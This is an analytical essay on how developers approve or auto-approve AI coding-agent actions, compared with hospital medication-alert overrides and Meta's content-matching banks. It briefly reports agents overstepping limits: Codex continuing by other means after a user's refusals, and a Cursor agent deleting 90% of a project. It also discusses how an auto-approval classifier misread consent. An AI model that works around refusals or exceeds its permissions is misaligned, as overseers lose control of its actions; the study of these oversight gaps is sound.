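These percentages are hard to compare mainly because they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage.

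Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional. A developer may keep manual approval because they work on a production database, where they have more opportunity to cause severe harm than someone using auto mode on a hobby project.

A model did the grading, and if it overlooks the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't report whether people checked the grades.

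Even if the difference is real, careless clicking may not explain all of it. The user's standing rules still apply under manual approval, so a harmful command could have run under the rule `Bash(python:*)` without anyone seeing a prompt. Auto mode suspends such rules, which may account for some of its advantage. Anthropic could check this by separating the harmful actions that a person approved from those that a rule allowed.

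On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, while Enterprise customers kept the old default for a time. Comparing harm across all sessions on both kinds of plan, before and after that date, would remove much of the effect of users choosing their own mode.

### Reports of mishandled files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is based on cases that people considered bad enough to report. Its 290 public reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

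User review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80, actions ran on automatic approval, typically because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. These counts add up to 111, so six reports must involve both. Model errors contributed to more reports (168), as did failures in the software around the model (218).

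In two of the paper's examples, a permission covers much more than the action that prompted it. In one, Codex asks to replace a word in a single file and offers not to ask again for `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user who accepts that offer also permits the same kind of edit to other files. In the other, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

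These reports can't show that automatic approval makes harm more likely, because sessions in which nothing goes wrong don't produce reports. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. These figures come from different products and periods, so comparing them can't reliably show whether automatic approval is more common in harmful sessions than in ordinary ones. A fair test would compare the settings in harmful sessions with those in similar sessions that ended well.

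### What developers say about their approvals

Salerno and colleagues asked developers about their own habits. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and built a survey from the recurring answers. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 participants, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. The researchers think the first figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

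The participants volunteered, many through professional contacts and online communities, and survey respondents mostly picked from prepared answers. The percentages show that practitioners are familiar with these habits, but they are weak evidence of how common the habits are among all users.

The interviews are more useful for understanding why developers check their agents carefully or don't. One developer worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, read nothing and only tested the result. A third had read horror stories about agents and become more cautious.

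Salerno and colleagues conclude from accounts like these that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not by itself evidence that someone wants the same decision made for them in future. It may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Hedwig's 90% threshold does not account for these possibilities. Applying the threshold to Claude Code's users is an inference, however, because the 97% figure combines all users' prompts, and individual users will fall on both sides of the threshold.

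An automated reviewer can make a similar mistake without storing any rule. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Sometimes it counted the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. There were only about nine misses in all, but the test is a rare record of an earlier approval being used to justify a later action.

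Refusals influence later cases less than approvals do. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by other means. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Claude Code's typical prompt also lets people save an approval but not a refusal, so stored permissions would tend to become more permissive even if people approved and refused with equal care.

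None of these studies follows a rule from one person to another. The nearest evidence concerns skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. Gao and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that developers commonly copy skills and adapt the working steps but leave the limits on behaviour largely unchanged. If they treat permission rules the same way, a rule written for one project could easily end up in another with more sensitive files.

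### Whether the agent has earned it

Developers may also check less because the agent has proved reliable, which would make checking less a sensible choice. The best evidence for this is in Anthropic's study of autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

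Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks also doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The interruptions don't necessarily show that users were checking for safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by stopping an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who steps in to correct a design is supervising the agent, but could still miss an upload. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

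The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so these users averaged at least about five sessions a day. Some of them may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning but needed time to find the setting.

From October 2025 to January 2026, autonomy rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If users had been responding only to what the agent could do, there should have been jumps. Either slowly growing trust or habit would produce a smooth rise.

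The number of steps to approve may matter more than either. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people supervise less where the work is hardest to check, whether or not the agent has earned their trust.

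A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when harm is hard to notice, as with leaked logs. In the reports of mishandled files where the user's awareness was known, 8% of affected users never noticed the harm, and those cases became public only through security researchers. Permission rules can also outlast the evidence behind them. `Bash(python:*)` specifies a program but no model, so it still applies when the user switches to a model with no track record.

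Asking people why they check less won't show whether they have become careless or are responding to the agent's reliability. The interviewee who stopped caring because the requests looked alike also reported paying less attention after the agent had performed reliably several times. In the survey, 31.8% said they step back after reliable performance, about as many as said they had become less careful. Usage records could better distinguish the two explanations, because each predicts different behaviour.

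| What to look at | If the agent has earned trust | If checking has lapsed through habit or fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar, riskier request after many routine ones | Slower answers, more refusals | The same quick approval |
| The weeks after the agent does visible damage | More refusals, some rules deleted | Little change |
| A switch to an unfamiliar model | More checking for a while | Little change |
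| The first prompts of the next day | Checking stays low | Checking recovers if fatigue was the cause |

The most direct evidence would be what a user examined before loosening control. A developer who looked at the results of thirty Python commands before writing a rule allowing such commands had some basis for it, unlike one who wrote the rule at the third prompt just to make the prompts stop. Planted commands would also help, since users whose trust is selective should catch them even while quickly approving everything else.

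Earned trust would show that a rule is reasonable, but not that anyone with authority adopted it. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through centrally managed settings, so that default is official policy whether or not it is a good one. An engineer may base a personal `python` rule on months of careful observation, but the company whose logs the rule exposes may not know it exists.

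## Hospital records of overridden medication alerts

Hospital records often let researchers judge whether a doctor was right to dismiss a medication warning, because a patient's chart contains the diagnosis, the laboratory results and what happened after the patient took the drug. Usage records from coding agents rarely show whether an approval was a mistake. Hospitals have also long turned dismissals into policy by switching off or narrowing the warnings that clinicians usually ignore.

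### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor enters a drug order into an electronic health record, software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, an alert holds the order until the doctor responds. The doctor can accept the alert and cancel or change the order, or override the alert and release the order, often after picking a reason from a menu.

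Many of the alert rules are very broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a 1,306-bed hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The hospital's software warns about the recorded allergen, drugs of the same class, and drugs in a broader allergen group. For example, an order for the diuretic furosemide triggers an alert if the patient has a recorded allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the recorded allergen itself.

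Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts. Rates elsewhere are usually lower but still high. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of alerts about harmful drug combinations and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. The average evidently depends a lot on which hospitals and alerts it includes.

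### Were the overrides right?

To determine whether overrides were appropriate, researchers have pharmacists, doctors or nurses compare a sample of them with patients' charts and written criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. In the studies that assessed appropriateness, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

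One of the studies, by Karen Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. The last column below shows its override rates multiplied by the share of overrides that failed the review, assuming the reviewed sample was typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
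| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. Anyone who saw only the override rates would have treated the two types alike. They would also have thought interaction alerts were working better than allergy alerts, because doctors overrode them less often. Nanji's later study of hospital inpatients found the same problem. About 60% of overrides were appropriate overall, but only 2.2% of those concerning kidney function were, according to *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* in Becker's Hospital Review.

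A high override rate is also a poor way to identify careless doctors. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates for interaction alerts. Of the 496 overrides, 338 (68.2%) were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers including sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

The appropriateness figures also need some caution. Reviewers judged 12% of overrides appropriate in Nanji's outpatient study and 68% in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, though both studies examined interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.84. This shows that they applied their own study's criteria consistently, but not that another team would have written the same criteria or sampled similar alerts.

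### Whether patients came to harm

In 2018, Adrian Wong and colleagues published a study of overrides in six intensive care units. They counted both adverse drug events, which are injuries from a drug, and potential ones, where a drug could have caused an injury. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 such events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference. This is good evidence that the chart reviewers' distinction matters to patients, though the total includes events that injured nobody. Intensive care patients are also unusually fragile, so the same mistake might do less harm on an ordinary ward.

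An earlier study by the same group found that most overrides did no harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) reports that the study drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts from intensive care and identified seven adverse drug events in its sample. These events were more likely when the clinician had been wrong to override the alert.

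Few studies look at harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. There is also little evidence that the alerts themselves help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* looked for research comparing care with and without interaction alerts, and found eight eligible studies published between 1990 and the end of 2024. Overriding an alert that protects nobody does not harm the patient, so the value of careful review depends partly on how good the hold was.

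Some hospitals add a second reviewer after the override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists checked some of these overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of the ones they checked. Prescribers accepted about four in five of those recommendations. The low rate of recommendations could mean that nearly all the overrides were harmless, or that the pharmacists had begun to rubber-stamp them. Telling which would require an independent review of the cases the pharmacists passed.

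### Fatigue, or bad alerts?

Hospital staff usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts without considering them after seeing too many irrelevant ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Most counted alerts, overrides or acceptances, which can't distinguish overrides caused by fatigue from overrides of useless alerts.

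Ray and colleagues suggest comparing different types of alert. If clinicians override all types at similar rates, whatever their relevance, fatigue is a plausible cause. If the rates differ, clinicians are probably still reading the alerts, though they may be misjudging some of them. The rates at the Birmingham hospital suggest fatigue. Its prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They also overrode 98.7% of alerts about the recorded allergen itself. Some of the overrides may have been sound, since an old allergy entry can be wrong. But prescribers who read each alert would probably have overridden a noticeably smaller share of those about life-threatening reactions.

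The reasons prescribers gave reveal little about why they overrode the alerts. The most common, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Logging the rationale for each release, as AWS advises, would have the same problem if reviewers can fill in the rationale with one click.

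### Workload and repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is that clinicians are overloaded, with too much work or too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is that they become desensitised, responding less to an alert as they get used to it.

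Ancker and colleagues used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccination, and 326,203 drug alerts. For each clinician, they compared the share of alerts accepted with the clinician's workload, the number of alerts per visit, and the share of alerts that were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year.

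The table shows how acceptance differed between clinicians after adjustment for the other factors. A ratio of 0.70 means that acceptance was 30% lower.

| Difference between clinicians | Reminders accepted | Drug alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| One more alert of that kind per visit | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| Repeats higher by five percentage points | 0.90 | 0.84 |

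Only the 0.70 and 0.90 figures are statistically reliable. Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts, so the study had little chance of detecting what lowered that rate further.

Workload itself made no detectable difference, but the study measured it by visits and patients per year. A part-time doctor with few visits a year can be as rushed on a given afternoon as a full-time one, and the records didn't cover time pressure or interruptions. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which overload alone doesn't explain. They suspect that the cause is an unmeasured difference between patients.

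The result for repeats is the most interesting for review queues, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Repetition may teach clinicians that an alert is uninformative. Ignoring reminders may also cause repetition, because a reminder about a missing test is likely to come back at the next visit if nobody orders the test. Separating these effects would take an experiment that suppressed repeats for only some clinicians, since a comparison between clinicians can't do it.

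In Turan's simulation, the reviewer's fatigue depends only on the number of earlier requests. If repetition does lower attention, that measure is incomplete, and fifty varied requests might reduce attention less than twenty identical ones. Coding agents already let users stop repeated requests by choosing "don't ask again", but that choice creates a standing rule.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the researchers cite a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

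The study also tracked repeat alerts for the same patient. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of the repeats, while those who accepted it the first time overrode 58.4%. Two other explanations fit these figures at least as well as precedent does. Clinicians overrode more than 99% of drug alerts overall, so 99.9% is barely above the usual rate. The patient's condition also may not have changed, in which case a careful doctor would decide the same way twice. Evidence of precedent would have to come from cases where the clinician repeated the old decision even though something relevant had changed, such as the patient's kidneys beginning to fail.

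### When the patient has taken the drug before

Poly and colleagues list the patient's having tolerated the drug before as one of the most common reasons for overriding an alert. A doctor who gives this reason is relying on a past case, but unlike with the release of `billing.log`, there is evidence from that case. If a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy took penicillin last year and had no reaction, that dose in effect tested the warning, and the evidence comes from the dose rather than from the decision to override.

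How much the test is worth depends on whether anyone would have noticed and recorded a reaction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the patient really is allergic, and that 80% of allergic patients would have a reaction that appears in the chart. If the chart shows a dose and no reaction, the chance of a real allergy falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If only 10% of allergic patients would have a recorded reaction, the chance falls only to about 18%. A ward nurse will probably see hives, so the first figure may often be more accurate for immediate reactions.

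In 70% of the Birmingham alerts, the patient had already received the drug at that hospital, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the software might safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. However, they did not check whether the earlier doses had caused a reaction, and they acknowledge that delayed or undocumented reactions could make this evidence misleading. They also note that some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them before.

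Prescribers overrode alerts almost equally often whether or not the hospital had a record of the patient receiving the drug before: 98.9% with a record and 98.8% without. Some may have learned about earlier doses from the patient or another hospital. Still, if past tolerance were the reason for most overrides, prescribers should have overridden noticeably fewer alerts when the hospital had no record of it. Past tolerance could have justified many of the overrides, but the prescribers would apparently have made them without it.

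This also complicates the chart reviews. The criteria in Poly and colleagues' studies generally accept earlier tolerance as a justification, so a reflexive override counts as justified if the chart happens to show an earlier dose that caused no problems. The reviewers judge whether the override was defensible, which matters most to the patient, but not whether the clinician thought about it. The latter determines what the same clinician will do when the chart shows no such dose.

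### From overrides to retired alerts

Under the written rule in Birmingham, doctors should reconsider when an alert appears, but they overrode 98.9% of alerts. This meets the first condition for a de facto policy, because past overrides predict doctors' decisions far better than the alert does. The records don't show whether a doctor who heeds an allergy alert has to explain it to colleagues, so it's unclear whether the second condition is met.

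Hospitals can also make the practice official. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville did so with a programme called Clickbusters. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe it in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Before the programme began in 2020, the hospital had 419 best-practice advisories, alerts that mostly prompt recommended care rather than warn about drugs. They appeared 488,425 times a week, and clinicians accepted 1.5% of them.

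Volunteers, many of them doctors with training in customising the record system, each chose alerts to review. To guide their choice, the organisers gave each group of related alerts a burden score based on

weekly appearances + 10 × weekly overrides of interrupting alerts

Flu vaccination alerts, for instance, appeared 39,740 times a week and included 6,681 such overrides, for a total of 106,550. Overrides therefore strongly influenced which alerts were reviewed, but they didn't settle the outcome. The volunteer had to look at a sample of cases, read the comments clinicians had left when overriding, check the medical evidence, and consult the people responsible for that area of care. According to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), the programme's sponsors or a clinical governance committee then decided on each recommended change.

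In two rounds of about three months, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 as they were. Alerts then appeared 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of these. VUMC News is wrong to describe all 71,227 as interrupting alerts, because the hospital had only 42,982 of those a week to begin with.

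The programme also gave participants points for each alert they improved, multiplied by the alert's burden and complexity, and a gift card for the largest reduction in clicks. These incentives favoured removing alerts, and no prize was offered for showing that a much-ignored alert was worth keeping. Participants still left 32 of 84 alerts unchanged, which suggests that the review steps had some effect apart from the incentives.

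The process required volunteers to test each change before release and told them to monitor the alert and related measures of care quality afterwards. McCoy and colleagues report the fall in alerts but no patient outcomes, so readers can't tell whether, or how often, a retired alert would have prevented an injury. The hospital could have found out by running the retired rules silently for a while and reading the charts of patients whose care would have triggered an alert.

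Clickbusters produced legitimate policy, which accumulated overrides alone do not, because someone looked at the cases behind the numbers and a body with authority adopted the change. McCoy and colleagues note that many hospitals don't get this far, partly because people disagree about which alerts to turn off or how to modify them.

A hospital can also weaken a hold without removing it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The higher levels probably cover more serious problems, so the level doesn't explain the whole difference. But when staff downgraded some categories to reminders, more of those prescriptions went through. Moving an alert to the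 lowest level came close to switching it off, and a committee might approve that more readily than removal because the alert still formally exists.

An alert that everyone overrides may also be broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify a patient's home medications, but appears when a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished an earlier step. The doctor can only dismiss it. Fixing the timing would preserve a check that the hospital would lose if it retired the alert because of its override rate.

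A fall in the override rate after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts is weak evidence that staff are reading alerts more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant interaction alerts. If pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without reading any alert more carefully.

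### Models that predict the override

Some researchers train a model on past responses to hide the alerts that clinicians would probably dismiss, instead of asking a committee to examine each alert. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, for example, describes several models trained to predict physicians' responses to alerts. The data came from 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, with 80% used for training and the rest for testing. The test used old records, so the models did not hide any alerts from clinicians.

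*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes one health system's use of such a model to hide shingles vaccine reminders when a clinician is unlikely to act on them. In a six-week pilot, the model cut the reminders by 42.2%, with a drop in vaccine orders that the paper describes as limited. The number of reminders clinicians responded to each day stayed stable. This result can't be carried over to overdose warnings, because a missed vaccine reminder is a fairly mild error and the patient may get another chance next year.

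Nanji's outpatient figures show the danger of predicting overrides. Doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney alerts, so a model based only on alert type would be about equally likely to hide both. Hiding the kidney alerts would remove the 22% that doctors accepted and make the existing mistakes permanent. An overridden kidney alert doesn't help the patient today, but while it remains visible, the hospital can rewrite it or train its doctors.

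Masud and colleagues similarly warn that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. Wong and colleagues' proposal avoids much of this problem. According to a summary of their intensive care study by CRICO, a medical malpractice insurer, they recommended suppressing alerts that clinicians override *appropriately*. A model built on that advice would have to be trained on chart reviewers' verdicts, which cost far more than a log of clicks. Models can instead predict prescribing errors, and *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review, lists some systems that do this and others that predict users' responses. Security teams face the same choice when they train models on analysts' decisions about alerts.

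### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a 16-year-old named Pablo Garcia was in the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

For children under 40 kilograms, the ordering software defaulted to doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. As EyeWorld recounts, it therefore multiplied a dose meant in milligrams by the boy's weight, and the order came out at 38½ tablets. An overdose alert appeared, but the doctor, who had dozens of unfinished tasks and other sick children to see, took it for "yet another annoying one" and went on.

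The order reached a nurse, Brooke Levitt, who thought the dose seemed like a lot. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Levitt considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The system confirmed that the intended dose was 39 tablets. Levitt wondered whether the boy might be in a research study and gave him the tablets. He had a severe seizure but later recovered.

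The barcode scan could not catch the mistake because it compared the tablets with an order that was already wrong. Levitt's doubt was the best remaining check, and the earlier release helped to weaken it. A second reviewer who finds `billing.log` marked "released" is in the same position.

Alert fatigue was only one of the causes. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists others from the hospital's investigation, including an overly complex ordering program, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, a busy pharmacy, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. One case can't show how often dismissed alerts lead to harm, and this one became famous because the dose was extreme. It does show that a series of people and checks can all fail when each relies on the one before.

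### A doctor's order and an agent's action

The basic difference between the hospital evidence and agent review is that a clinician overrides a machine's warning about an order a person wrote, while a reviewer in an agent queue overrides a check on an action a machine proposed.

By the time an alert appears, the doctor has usually seen the patient and chosen the drug for a reason, while the rule behind the alert uses much less information. If the alert flags furosemide because of an antibiotic allergy, the doctor can be right to dismiss it in a second, because most of the thinking came earlier. By contrast, a reviewer may not have thought about the upload of `billing.log` before the prompt appears, and neither may anyone else. The release may be the only human judgement of the action, so a four-second decision involves far less thought.

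After a doctor overrides an alert, the order also passes through a pharmacist and a nurse, who can still catch a mistake, although neither did in Garcia's case. But an agent's command typically runs as soon as someone approves it.

Doctors who respond to medication alerts are judging objections to their own orders, and may be slow to admit a mistake. A separate reviewer of an agent's action has an advantage here because they didn't choose the action, though a user who wants the task finished may still be inclined to approve it.

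The difference matters most when an organisation removes a check. A trained doctor still decides what to prescribe after a hospital switches off a useless allergy alert, but if a company stops holding an AI agent's uploads because reviewers nearly always released them, the agent decides what to upload.

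## Rulings, audits and agreement studies in content moderation

Repeated releases can weaken a check, as with overridden medication alerts, but stored decisions can also make a system stricter, as in a case from Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs reviewers to decide whether posts break its rules, and its software applies some of their decisions to other posts. Users who lose an appeal to Meta can ask the Oversight Board, a body Meta created, to take up their case. The Board publishes its rulings with reasons.

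### One cartoon in a matching bank

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) is about a drawing that a Facebook user in Colombia posted as a comment in September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing. The drawing imitates the crest of the national police but shows three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022. By then it had been viewed three times, and no user had reported it.

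The removal began with a decision about another copy of the image:

1. A reviewer wrongly judged that the cartoon broke Meta's rule on dangerous organisations.
2. Software converted the image into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and stored it in a Media Matching Service bank. This bank was for content about criminal organisations.
3. The software compared images on the platform with the bank. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or to search existing posts as well, which is how a decision can reach a comment from 16 months earlier.
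4. When an image matched, the software took the action Meta had set for that bank. Some banks add a warning screen or tell the software to leave an image alone. This one removed every copy it found.

The user appealed. Meta kept the comment down but cited a different rule, the one on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The new reason for the same outcome suggests that the first decision influenced the second, but the record would look the same if a reviewer had independently mistaken the cartoon for a threat.

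Other users who appealed removals of the cartoon were more successful, winning 210 of 215 appeals (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the bank entry in place, so the software could keep removing copies that reviewers had repeatedly found acceptable.

Meta had a system for catching this, and the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team at about the time the user's comment was removed. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the resulting penalties only after the Board took the case.

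The 215 appeals understate the damage because many people never appeal. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing that number, arguing that the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

The case also refines the earlier argument that corrections in a queue mostly turn refusals into releases. Appeals released 210 posts, but none corrected the stored rule. Each correction was in effect a "once" decision applied to a mistake that had been made as an "always" decision.

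The Board recommended that Meta reassess bank entries that lead to many appeals, most of which succeed, set a time limit for removing mistaken entries, and publish error rates for its banks under each content policy.

### What Meta has done since

Meta partly accepted the first two recommendations and rejected the third. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some Meta teams were adopting. The circuit breaker pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. This gives a successful appeal the lasting effect that the 210 appeals lacked. Meta declined to publish error rates because figures for individual banks might confuse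 people and would give an incomplete picture of its enforcement.

By the end of 2024, Meta had built a system to detect entries that match a large volume of harmless content. The system pauses enforcement when it finds a spike, and staff are supposed to review the entry within 36 hours. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta added that the pause becomes permanent if reviewers miss the deadline. Meta now considers the Board's second recommendation complete.

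The permanent pause fixes the failure in the cartoon case, where an ignored alert left a bad entry running. But people who want a banned image back on the platform might exploit it by posting enough copies to cause a spike and hoping that reviewers are too busy to respond. Meta doesn't say whether every bank follows this default. It would be a strange choice for a bank of child abuse images, where wrongly leaving an image up is much worse than wrongly removing one.

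Outsiders also cannot tell how well the new system works. Meta shared its guidance with the Board confidentially, and its public update includes no figures on how often reviewers meet the deadline. The Board had asked for a year of such data before it would count the recommendation as implemented.

Agent permissions could use a similar circuit breaker, but it would work mainly for rules that are too strict, because people rarely complain when an action is wrongly released. Rules that are too permissive would need another trigger, such as a second review of a sample of released actions.

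Stored decisions can also pass between organisations. In a public comment on the cartoon case, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) noted that Meta shares a database of hashes with several other companies. CDT could not tell whether Meta's own bank included those hashes. There is no sign that the cartoon reached the shared database, but a mistaken entry there could affect users of platforms whose reviewers had never seen the image.

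### Exceptions that became a system

Unlike the matching bank, Meta's cross-check programme kept up posts that the ordinary process would have removed. It became widely known in 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, her disclosures showed that the programme covered millions of accounts. Meta then asked the Board for advice.

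The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes two routes to extra review. In the first, software selects posts by features such as their likely reach and the chance that removing them would be a mistake. The second covers posts from accounts on lists that Meta keeps, which include governments, news organisations and business partners. When a post from a listed account appears to break a rule, it stays up during further reviews. A post can go through up to five reviews, and the process ends as soon as one of them finds the post acceptable.

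Under this stopping rule, any disagreement between reviewers leaves the post up. Suppose each reviewer independently misjudges one post in ten. If the first review wrongly flags a harmless post, and two more reviewers must agree before Meta removes it, the chance of removal is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a harmful post that the first review correctly flags will stay up if either of the next two reviewers makes a mistake, which has a 19% chance. With four further reviews instead of two, the chance of removing the harmless post falls to 0.01%, but the chance of leaving the harmful one up rises to 34%.

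Delay adds to the harm because, as Meta told the Board, posts get most of their views soon after they go up. Decisions on listed accounts' posts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States. One post waited 222 days. In an earlier case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The images stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a review backlog.

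Some listed accounts were protected because of past decisions. One category was "historically over-enforced" accounts, whose posts Meta had often removed by mistake. These repeated errors led to a lasting exception, which may well be fair to the account holder but also protects posts that have nothing in common with the earlier ones. Meta also considered how senior the executives dealing with a mistake would be, so an account could qualify because its owner was able to make trouble for the company.

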